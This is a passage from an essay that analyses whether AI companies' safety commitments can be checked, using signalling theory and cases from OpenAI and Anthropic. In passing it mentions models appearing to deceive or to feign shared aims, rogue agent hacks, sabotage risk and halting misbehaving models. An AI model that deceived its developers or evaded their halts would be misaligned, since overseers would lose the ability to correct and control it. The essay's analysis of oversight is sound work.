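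A vague reason is evidence of a company's sincerity only if sincere companies give such reasons more often than insincere ones do. It doesn't matter that sincere companies give vague reasons more often than they publish tests. Repeating the reason in five interviews doesn't make it better evidence, since a company that gives it once in bad faith will probably give it five times.

The result in the example depends mostly on the 5%, which is also the easiest number to get wrong. A company that runs dozens of tests can usually find one on which a new model did worse, whatever its real reason for withholding the model. If that raised the 5% to 30%, the listener would be only about 63% confident after seeing the published failure, hardly more than after hearing the vague reason. Published tests are more persuasive when the company named them before it knew the results.

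### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still carry information, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much. In the model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender can credibly reveal only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in.

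Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 10, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants to set controls at that level, and the company wants them one point lower. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a company with a model at 6 would say 5, and the regulator would soon stop believing the company's numbers.

But the company can truthfully say "above 7" or "below 7". The regulator then sets controls at the middle of that range, 8.5 or 3.5. A company with a model at 8 would like controls at 7, which is closer to 8.5 than to 3.5, so it has no reason to lie. A company with a model at 6 would like controls at 5, which is closer to 3.5, so it tells the truth too. A company with a model at exactly 7 would like controls at 6, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which it says.

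If the company and the regulator were half a point apart, three ranges would be possible. At 2.5 points apart, the regulator could learn nothing from what the company said. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the two extremes, full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, but talk is no more informative than babbling when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

A company may give a coarse answer such as "not safe enough" in good faith, because nobody would have reason to believe a more precise one unless they could check it. AI companies and the public share an interest in avoiding a disaster. They differ more on how much delay is worth accepting to make one less likely, which is usually the issue in a contested decision.

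### Costs that a false statement would not repay

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) studies how people convey information when words alone aren't enough, using education as its example. Employers can't see how productive an applicant is, but they can see a degree. Suppose one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, and employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

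A unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5. Workers who get 1.5 units earn 2, and those who don't study earn 1. Less productive workers would keep only 0.5 after paying for their education, so they don't study. More productive workers would keep 1.25, so they study. Employers can then tell the groups apart, even if the education taught nobody anything.

An expensive gesture can therefore be uninformative, because a signal is informative only if it costs more for the people who would be faking it. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

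Withholding a model is only partly credible as evidence that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model is likely to bring lawsuits and scandals, so a company with such a model loses less by withholding it than a company whose model is safe and would sell well. But a company with a disappointing model also loses little by withholding it, which makes a cancelled launch weak evidence of danger. The cancellation is good evidence only that the company didn't have a product that was both safe and profitable.

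CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI partly by when the sender bears the cost. A company that "ties its hands" by publicly promising to test its models faces embarrassment later if it breaks the promise. A company that builds a testing facility pays at the start. Continuing checks on how a company uses its chips cost it something every year, and an investment in models that people can interpret more easily may partly pay for itself over time. A public promise that nobody can check is a weak signal, because the company is embarrassed only if somebody notices the broken promise.

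*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. Announcing a safety team is easy to fake, but giving that team the power to stop a launch is harder, as long as outsiders can tell whether it has that power.

Spence excluded from his analysis people who speak often enough to care about being believed next time, as AI executives do. A reputation for accuracy can make even cheap talk persuasive, but only if listeners eventually find out which earlier statements were true. They sometimes find out whether claims about a model's capabilities were true, but they may wait years for a lawsuit to reveal why a company acted as it did.

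### When silence is informative

A speaker who cannot lie convincingly may still withhold information. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can prove how good their products are or keep quiet, but can't make false claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this inability to lie at the opposite end of a continuum from cheap talk. A company's published test results belong in between, because the company could falsify them, but outside testers or its own staff might expose it.

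Grossman and Milgrom found that, under the right conditions, buyers can infer from a seller's silence that it is hiding something bad. For example, five companies might have models that give dangerous answers 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. If all five keep quiet, customers assume the average, about 15%, so the company at 1% gains by publishing its result. Customers then assume about 19% for the other four, so the company at 5% publishes too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, and customers can infer that its figure is bad.

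Economists call this *unravelling*, and it often fails to happen. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind it and review what happens when they don't hold. Several of the failures have close parallels in AI:

- Disclosure may be costly. A company that publishes details of an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers, so its silence may be responsible.
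- The company may not have the information. A drug company that must publish every study of side effects may run fewer studies, and an AI company can avoid bad results by not looking for them.
- Listeners may be too trusting. Patients go on believing that their own hospital is above average when it publishes nothing.
- The news may hurt the whole industry. Cigarette makers all kept quiet about long-term harm, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, because the subject itself put customers off.

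The very best sometimes keep quiet too. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about companies that are unsure what their audience wants, cites research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give two core conditions for full disclosure: the audience knows that the speaker has the information, and disclosing it costs nothing. OpenAI came close to meeting both in the case of the missing GPT-6.1 scores, since it had talked about the results in public and had published similar scores before.

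But unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which results are good. Customers choosing between models on sale all prefer fewer dangerous answers. When a company has cancelled a model, though, a terrible score makes the cancellation look wise and the company's training look reckless, while a mild score does the reverse. OpenAI might have had reason to withhold either. A listener can fairly trust the announcement less because the scores are missing, but can't infer whether they were terrible or mild.

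### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic probably made the most expensive safety statement by an AI company in 2026 when it refused to lift two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems and label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

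Anthropic still refused. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump then banned the company from government agencies, giving the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March and went to court. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

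The refusal is much better evidence than a published principle, because Anthropic knew of the threats before it refused. A company that had written the two restrictions only to look good would have dropped them when threatened. So the refusal makes it more likely that the restrictions mattered to Anthropic.

How much it raises them depends partly on how much Anthropic expected to lose, which may be less than the headlines suggest. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the law behind the designation was narrow and that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected. He was reassuring those customers, so he had an interest in saying this too, but it still suggests that the losses would be limited. Losses that Anthropic didn't foresee in February, such as the defeat in September, shouldn't count, because they don't show what the company was willing to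 give up when it made the decision.

A refusal that hurts a company can also benefit it. Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, and a public stand against the Pentagon could win it customers and help it recruit engineers. Suppose that a company that cared about the restrictions would refuse 70% of the time, and one that cared only about its business would refuse 10% of the time. A listener who began with even odds that the company cared should be about 88% confident after it refused. If the publicity was valuable enough that the second company would refuse 35% of the time, the listener should be only about 67% confident. Much of the argument between Anthropic's admirers and its critics is about how likely a company that cared only about its business would be to refuse, which can't be learned from the refusal alone.

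Anthropic can be sincere about a belief, and make large sacrifices for it, and still be wrong. Its case against fully autonomous weapons rests partly on the claim that current AI systems aren't reliable enough to run them. That is a hazard claim, and people could test it by measuring how often such systems pick the wrong target in realistic trials. The appeals court didn't test this claim, because the court was deciding whether the government could lawfully treat Anthropic as a risk.

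The effect of the refusal is even less certain. The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI became public the same day as Trump's ban, so the refusal protected people from surveillance and unreliable weapons only to the extent that other suppliers' contracts and the military's own rules prohibited those uses.

The credit also shouldn't carry over to Anthropic's other decisions. Spence noted that a signal can be informative for one kind of job and useless for another, because the difficulty of acquiring it may depend on the ability one job requires but not on the ability the other requires. Anthropic's willingness to lose military business over surveillance is evidence about how much it cares about surveillance, but it has very little bearing on whether the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the danger to the world's software.

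## What a checkable commitment must specify

Outsiders could see that Anthropic kept to its two restrictions on military use because it had written down which uses it would not allow. Most safety promises are harder to judge. A *commitment* is a public statement that binds the speaker to a future act, which the speaker can then do or fail to do. "We take safety seriously" is not a commitment, because nothing the company did would clearly break it. "We will test our models thoroughly before release" is a weak commitment. If the company ran a single test on the afternoon before a launch, its executives and critics could disagree about whether it had kept its word, with no way to settle the argument.

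### Eight details

The promise about testing becomes checkable when the company fills in eight details:

- Who acts. "We" can mean anyone in the company, and after a reorganisation it can mean no one.
- What they do. "Test" could mean a week of attempted break-ins or a few questions typed into a chat window.
- What triggers the act. The company might test every model or only those more capable than its last one, and it needs a threshold for what counts as a bad result.
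- By when. A result that arrives three weeks before a launch can still change the plan.
- How they measure it. As with GPT-6.2 Astra, the result can depend on whether the safety filters are on.
- Who sees the evidence. This could be the public, a regulator, an outside tester or only the company's own staff.
- What exceptions there are, and who can grant them.
- What happens if the company fails.

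A promise that specifies all eight might read: "Our biosecurity team will give every new model a named 200-question exam on biological weapons, three weeks before customers can use the model and with its safety filters off. If the model gets more than 40 questions right, we will not release it until an outside laboratory has spent a week trying to get past the filters and failed. The laboratory will publish the results. Only our board can make an exception, and it must announce the exception the same day. If we miss a step, we will withdraw the model until we have completed that step."

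People can judge whether a company kept a promise only if the promise includes a measure and a deadline. A promise can be checked without a penalty attached, but the company then has less reason to keep it.

Companies are often vaguest about who sees the evidence. In the Seoul pledges of 2024, they agreed to be open about how they carried out their commitments, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) considers what developers should tell outsiders under those pledges. Its list includes who is testing a model, what resources they have and how much time they get. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "outside experts tested the model" means three days of work or three months.

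*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### If-then commitments

The trigger is difficult to write because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous, or whether it will. One solution is an *if-then commitment*: if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if it needs more time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, sets out this form and argues for it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

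For example, X could be the ability to talk a novice through making a biological weapon. Y could be filters that users can't easily get past and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. The company tests for X while it develops the model. If the model gets close to X, the company starts work on Y. If the model reaches X before Y is ready, the company waits until Y is ready.

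Karnofsky's main argument was that people can agree to a conditional commitment like this without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice make a weapon can sign, expecting never to have to act on the promise, and someone who thinks it will happen next year can sign too and start building the safeguards. Members of a sailing club can likewise agree to cancel a race if the wind passes 30 knots, even if they disagree about the forecast.

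A company that promises only to be careful has to decide what "careful" means once it has a finished product and a launch date, when it has the most reason to be lenient. It can decide more calmly beforehand. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks that set standards in advance, including Anthropic's scaling policy, and sixteen companies had said they would write similar ones.

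But an if-then commitment doesn't help if nobody wrote it in time. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists triggers that a cautious person might have chosen in 2020, such as a model appearing to behave deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. The post points out that models have since done all or nearly all of these things, and concludes that companies should pause as if they had promised to.

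This shows how easily people get used to something that would once have alarmed them. But the imagined promise has serious gaps as a commitment. "What looks like" deception might include a chatbot inventing a reference, so a company that had signed the promise would not have known when to stop. It also would not have known when it could start again, because by the post's own account nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate.

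Companies still leave out the second of these. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Unless Anthropic specifies how much the classifiers have to improve, it can end the pause after any improvement. It also delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Of these two conditions for starting training, outsiders can check only the date.

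### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its "Superalignment" team, which Jan Leike later left, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Compute is computing power, in practice time on expensive chips.

The number made the pledge sound exact, but OpenAI didn't specify how it would calculate the share. The pledge could have meant a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 chips for all four years, or a fifth of one year's work on those chips, spread over four years. To see how much this matters, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total computing power then doubled every year.

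| What "20%" might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, all the time | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's work on those chips, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same amount, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

Under the most generous interpretation, the researchers get fifteen times as much computing power as under the least generous. The pledge was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", though people often misremember it as a fifth of all the company's computing power.

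When Leike left in May 2024, he also complained that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team. Days later Fortune reported that the team had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, citing about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had never made clear whether it would provide the 20% evenly across the years or mostly in the fourth.

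That August, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This was more generous than the original in that it left out "secured to date". But it was much easier to satisfy, because "safety efforts" could include ordinary work such as stopping ChatGPT from giving out dangerous recipes. The 2023 announcement also said that many teams would contribute, but to controlling superintelligent AI.

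It is hard to say that OpenAI broke the pledge, even if Fortune's sources were right about everything. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that it always meant to do most of the work late, or that other teams' work counts. But it is also hard to see how OpenAI could show it had kept the pledge, because it never named anyone to count the chips. The reporting is good evidence that the team got much less than a normal reader of the announcement would have expected. OpenAI could have prevented most of the dispute by publishing how many chip-hours it planned to provide each year and, later, how many it had provided.

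### Anthropic's 14 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to slow down AI companies and described the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. One is a waiting period meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which help build still better ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the commitment in full in a critical post, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

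The promise states who will act and for how long, and it is much more specific than a promise to slow down. But several of its other terms could cause disputes.

A checkable commitment must first specify which models it covers. A new model might be better than any rival at programming and worse at biology, or better than Anthropic's previous model but not OpenAI's. Anthropic would have to decide whether the model advances the frontier in either case.

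The rule must also specify when training ends. Companies usually train a model in stages and can try out unfinished versions. Researchers might be able to use one of these versions before training ends without breaking the rule as written. And if Anthropic started counting after an early stage, the 14 days could run out before the model was ready to use.

The hardest term to apply is "research aimed at", because it depends on the purpose of the work, and people can describe the same work as having different purposes. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Some work serves both safety and capability research. For example, an engineer might ask the model to speed up a program that Anthropic uses both to test models for dangerous behaviour and to train them. Amodei mentions that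 AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. Better data makes a better model, but an engineer who asks for a filter may not think of it as capability research.

The public couldn't see a breach, because it would happen inside the company, probably before customers had heard of the model. Anthropic could record which model handled each request, so its staff could check whether anyone used the new model during the 14 days. They would then have to work out what the requests were for.

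Some outsiders may be able to do this too. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. In November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Evaluators who can measure that could probably notice a new model doing research too early, if checking the 14 days is part of their job.

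Employees who saw a breach would have a less obvious way to report it. Anthropic has a policy for staff who want to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But the current version of the scaling policy took effect in July, more than four months before Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period, so a breach of the waiting period might not count as a breach of the policy. Anthropic could fix this by adding the waiting period to the scaling policy, and Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

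### A precise promise can be too small

Häggström's complaint is that the promise does too little, not that it is vague. In an earlier post, he compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to about 50. Häggström wanted the driver to stop the car, and after reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have written 85 rather than 50.

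Häggström calculates that if Anthropic can no longer stop AI after six more generations of models, and no progress happens during each 14-day wait, the promise delays the disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers even that optimistic, because there may be fewer than six generations left. He also objects that Amodei wants the law to impose a much longer wait, 60 to 90 days at first, but won't adopt one while competitors are free not to.

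This argument is about whether the promise is adequate, and Anthropic could keep its promise without answering it. Häggström could make the calculation only because Amodei had given a number. In September, when Amodei had called for a slowdown without giving a number, Häggström had to guess the speed, and he guessed too generously. So a precise promise is useful even to people who think it is far too small, because they can calculate how far it falls short.

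In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

| What the company does | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waits 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
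| Waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's group also estimated the effect of Anthropic's decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", but the group's median estimate was that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. The length of time a company promises is a poor guide to what the promise will achieve. Research continues during the six weeks, which happen only once, whereas the 14 days would apply again to every new frontier model.

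Anthropic can reply to Häggström that it never presented the 14 days as enough. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step. According to the Straits Times, he said that Anthropic may lengthen it and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Lifland thought the delay was too short but not negligible, and good practice for longer ones. If Congress eventually requires 60 days, it will help if a company has already learned which kinds of work are hard to classify.

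This is a fair defence of starting small, but it leaves unclear what the experiment is testing, and "may lengthen" is compatible with never lengthening. Anthropic could fix this by naming the date when it will publish what it learned and the result that would lead it to wait 30 days instead of 14. Even that wouldn't satisfy Häggström, who thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Better wording won't resolve that disagreement, which is about how dangerous the technology is and what one company can achieve by holding back.

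### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors models from training to release. In it, OpenAI says it can halt the output of a model in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Nine days before publication, OpenAI announced Control Room, which it called a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

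The claim about 35 seconds is easy to falsify, since one halt that took 50 seconds would count against it. But almost nobody outside OpenAI can order a halt or watch one to time it. Lack of access is the main obstacle for outsiders checking this claim, whereas the 20% pledge would have been hard to check even with full access to OpenAI's records, because nobody knew what to count.

An outside evaluator with that access could check it fairly easily by ordering halts at random times without warning and timing them. If 3% of halts were too slow, the chance of 100 fast ones in a row would be less than 5%. So 100 successful drills in a row would be good evidence that the system fails less than 3% of the time, at least under the conditions in the drills. The evaluator should also report the slowest halt, because the average could be 35 seconds even if one halt took ten minutes.

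OpenAI is also claiming an ability without promising to use it. If a model starts attacking another company's computers and nobody notices for two hours, it runs for two hours and 35 seconds. Stopping the output also doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as copying a password or starting a program on someone else's machine. To turn the claim into a commitment, OpenAI would have to specify what model behavior requires a halt, who must order it and how quickly they must act.

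### Promising only what is easy to measure

If outsiders give companies credit only for promises they can check, companies have a reason to promise whatever is easiest to check. For example, it is much easier to measure how quickly a company carries out a halt than to find out whether its staff would recognise when to order one. Similarly, a school judged only on exam results may cut music lessons, even if nobody there thinks music is worthless.

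Anthropic's archive of old safety goals has an example of both the benefit and the risk. In February 2026 the company set a goal to build a system for finding *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the system had to do at least as well as all the participants combined in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The goal concerned filters for chemical and biological weapons and had a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic wrote that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding.

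Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. It had compared its automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. It removed the goal from its current list but kept the original wording online, so readers can compare the result with the promise. That is more than OpenAI provided for its 20% pledge, although Anthropic itself judged the comparison.

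But Anthropic had also said it wanted the system because it hoped eventually to stay ahead of government-backed attackers, who might have large teams trying to get past its filters. Beating a few hundred bounty hunters is a sensible step towards that, and the company could measure it within a year. It doesn't show that the filters would hold against a government, and the February goal included no test of that.

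## Escape clauses, revisions and the dropped pause pledge

A company can usually rewrite its promise before anyone checks it, even if the promise is precise and easy to measure. Suppose a restaurant promises a free meal to anyone who waits more than 30 minutes, but notes on its sign that the terms may change. Charging a customer who has waited 40 minutes breaks the promise. If the owner changes the 30 to 60 when nobody is waiting, the promise is worse but hasn't been broken. If the owner makes the same change when a customer has already waited 29 minutes, the customer will feel cheated, even though the terms allowed it.

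Anthropic says it always meant its Responsible Scaling Policy to change, and it has revised the policy eight times since 2023. Anthropic would break its word if it violated the version in force. Since February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause, people have disputed whether replacing one version with another can also count as breaking its word.

### From a pledge to pause to public goals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, packages of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build bigger models grew faster than its safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces the commitment from an online argument, where Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted it to correct someone who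 doubted that the policy said when the company would pause.

The pledge had an escape clause from the start, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, required only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This made the clause easier to invoke, because an ordinary competitor could meet the new condition, while hardly any company would have met the old one. If Anthropic used the clause, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

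Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop most government-backed thieves from stealing a model is now only a recommendation, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

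In exchange, Anthropic added a roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The goals "are not hard commitments", but Anthropic will grade them in public. The report covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use and explains why the company thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If that explanation relies heavily on what rivals are doing, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

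The policy still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a *highly capable* model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it can't match them. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply. Competitors keep their unreleased models private, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that none of them is close.

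Williams and Freund say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that the change didn't lower any protection already in place.

| Version | In force from | Main change to pausing, thresholds or oversight | Redline (copy with changes marked) |
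|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pledge to pause, except in an "extreme emergency" | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' behaviour; tests every six months instead of three | No |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research in two | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause; adds Risk Reports and the roadmap | No |
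| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold; notes that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Yes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again | Yes |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

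### The threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI takes over AI research. Under version 2.2, a model crossed the lower of two thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

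The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic changed the wording to escape a commitment that was about to come due. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that many staff could see early discussion of such a rewrite in January 2025, long before Opus 4.6. Anthropic also still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models of that strength. But the company avoided having to decide, under the old wording, a question it had just described as close.

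Anthropic then changed the remaining threshold twice. In April it explained that the threshold meant twice the progress in what AI can do, not twice the productivity of its researchers. The difference is large because progress compounds. If training normally becomes 9 times more effective in a year, two years' progress in one year would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also specifies that AI does not cross the threshold if its help only keeps progress from slowing. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. Suppose that AI used to improve by 10 points a year, but progress has become harder, and human researchers alone would now manage only 5. If they still manage 10 with AI's help, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise be, but the threshold is not crossed because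 the overall pace hasn't changed.

It is reasonable to want a threshold to mark that. But the decision made the threshold harder to cross, and it took effect a week before 15 July, the cutoff date for the August Risk Report's coverage of Anthropic's models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

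### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic explained the February rewrite in an announcement on the same day. It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so one company can't bring it down to an acceptable level. This is true, but one company's pause could still reduce the danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 7.8%. The pause would make the world more dangerous only if the chance for each of the other four rose above about 2.5%.

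Because a criminal can switch to a rival's model, Anthropic's argument is stronger for misuse by customers than for accidents inside the company.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that a pause would make the other companies more dangerous. According to the policy, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. After a real pause, people could check whether rivals released models sooner or cut their testing, whether the company's safety researchers left, and whether other companies stopped copying its safeguards. In February, Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was making a prediction.

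There have been a few short pauses since then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, as OpenAI had done. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei called delays such as the November pause on releases "costly". But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause.

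One day's share price is only weak evidence against the idea that investors punish a company for holding back when its competitors don't, and investors may have been reacting to something else in Amodei's essay. The share price also makes the November pause a less impressive sacrifice. None of these pauses lasted long enough to show whether a company that stopped for a year would lose its influence.

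Amodei conceded part of the point in a footnote to that essay. His "race to the top" is the idea that a careful company's example leads its rivals to improve. He wrote that this still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. So Anthropic would lose some of its influence by falling behind, but not all of it. The argument depends on how much it would lose, and Anthropic hasn't given an estimate.

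Anthropic's defenders also argue that thresholds distort a company's judgement when crossing one means stopping work, because the company then has a strong reason to find that its model hasn't crossed it. If they are right, Anthropic should have become readier to declare thresholds crossed once it no longer had to pause. METR's doubts about the July models suggest that Anthropic is still reluctant, but one borderline case isn't enough to be sure, and declaring a threshold crossed still brings bad publicity and extra obligations.

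The best-supported premise is that tests left a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

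Outsiders could test how ambiguous the threshold is by giving the same results to several independent teams and asking each whether the model had crossed it. If nearly all of them agreed, the threshold would be clearer than Anthropic suggests. But even real ambiguity is a poor reason to drop a pause pledge, because a company that is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold can act as if it has. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it turned on stricter biological safeguards without being sure it needed them. By its own account, the ambiguity mainly weakened its case that other companies and governments should act.

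Finally, Anthropic argued that it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security, SL5, that could withstand the most capable government hackers, and judged it "currently not possible". Security experts can check that claim. But version 3.0 also moved the level below, SL4, into the recommendations for industry, and SL4 may be possible even if SL5 isn't.

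### Whether Anthropic broke its word

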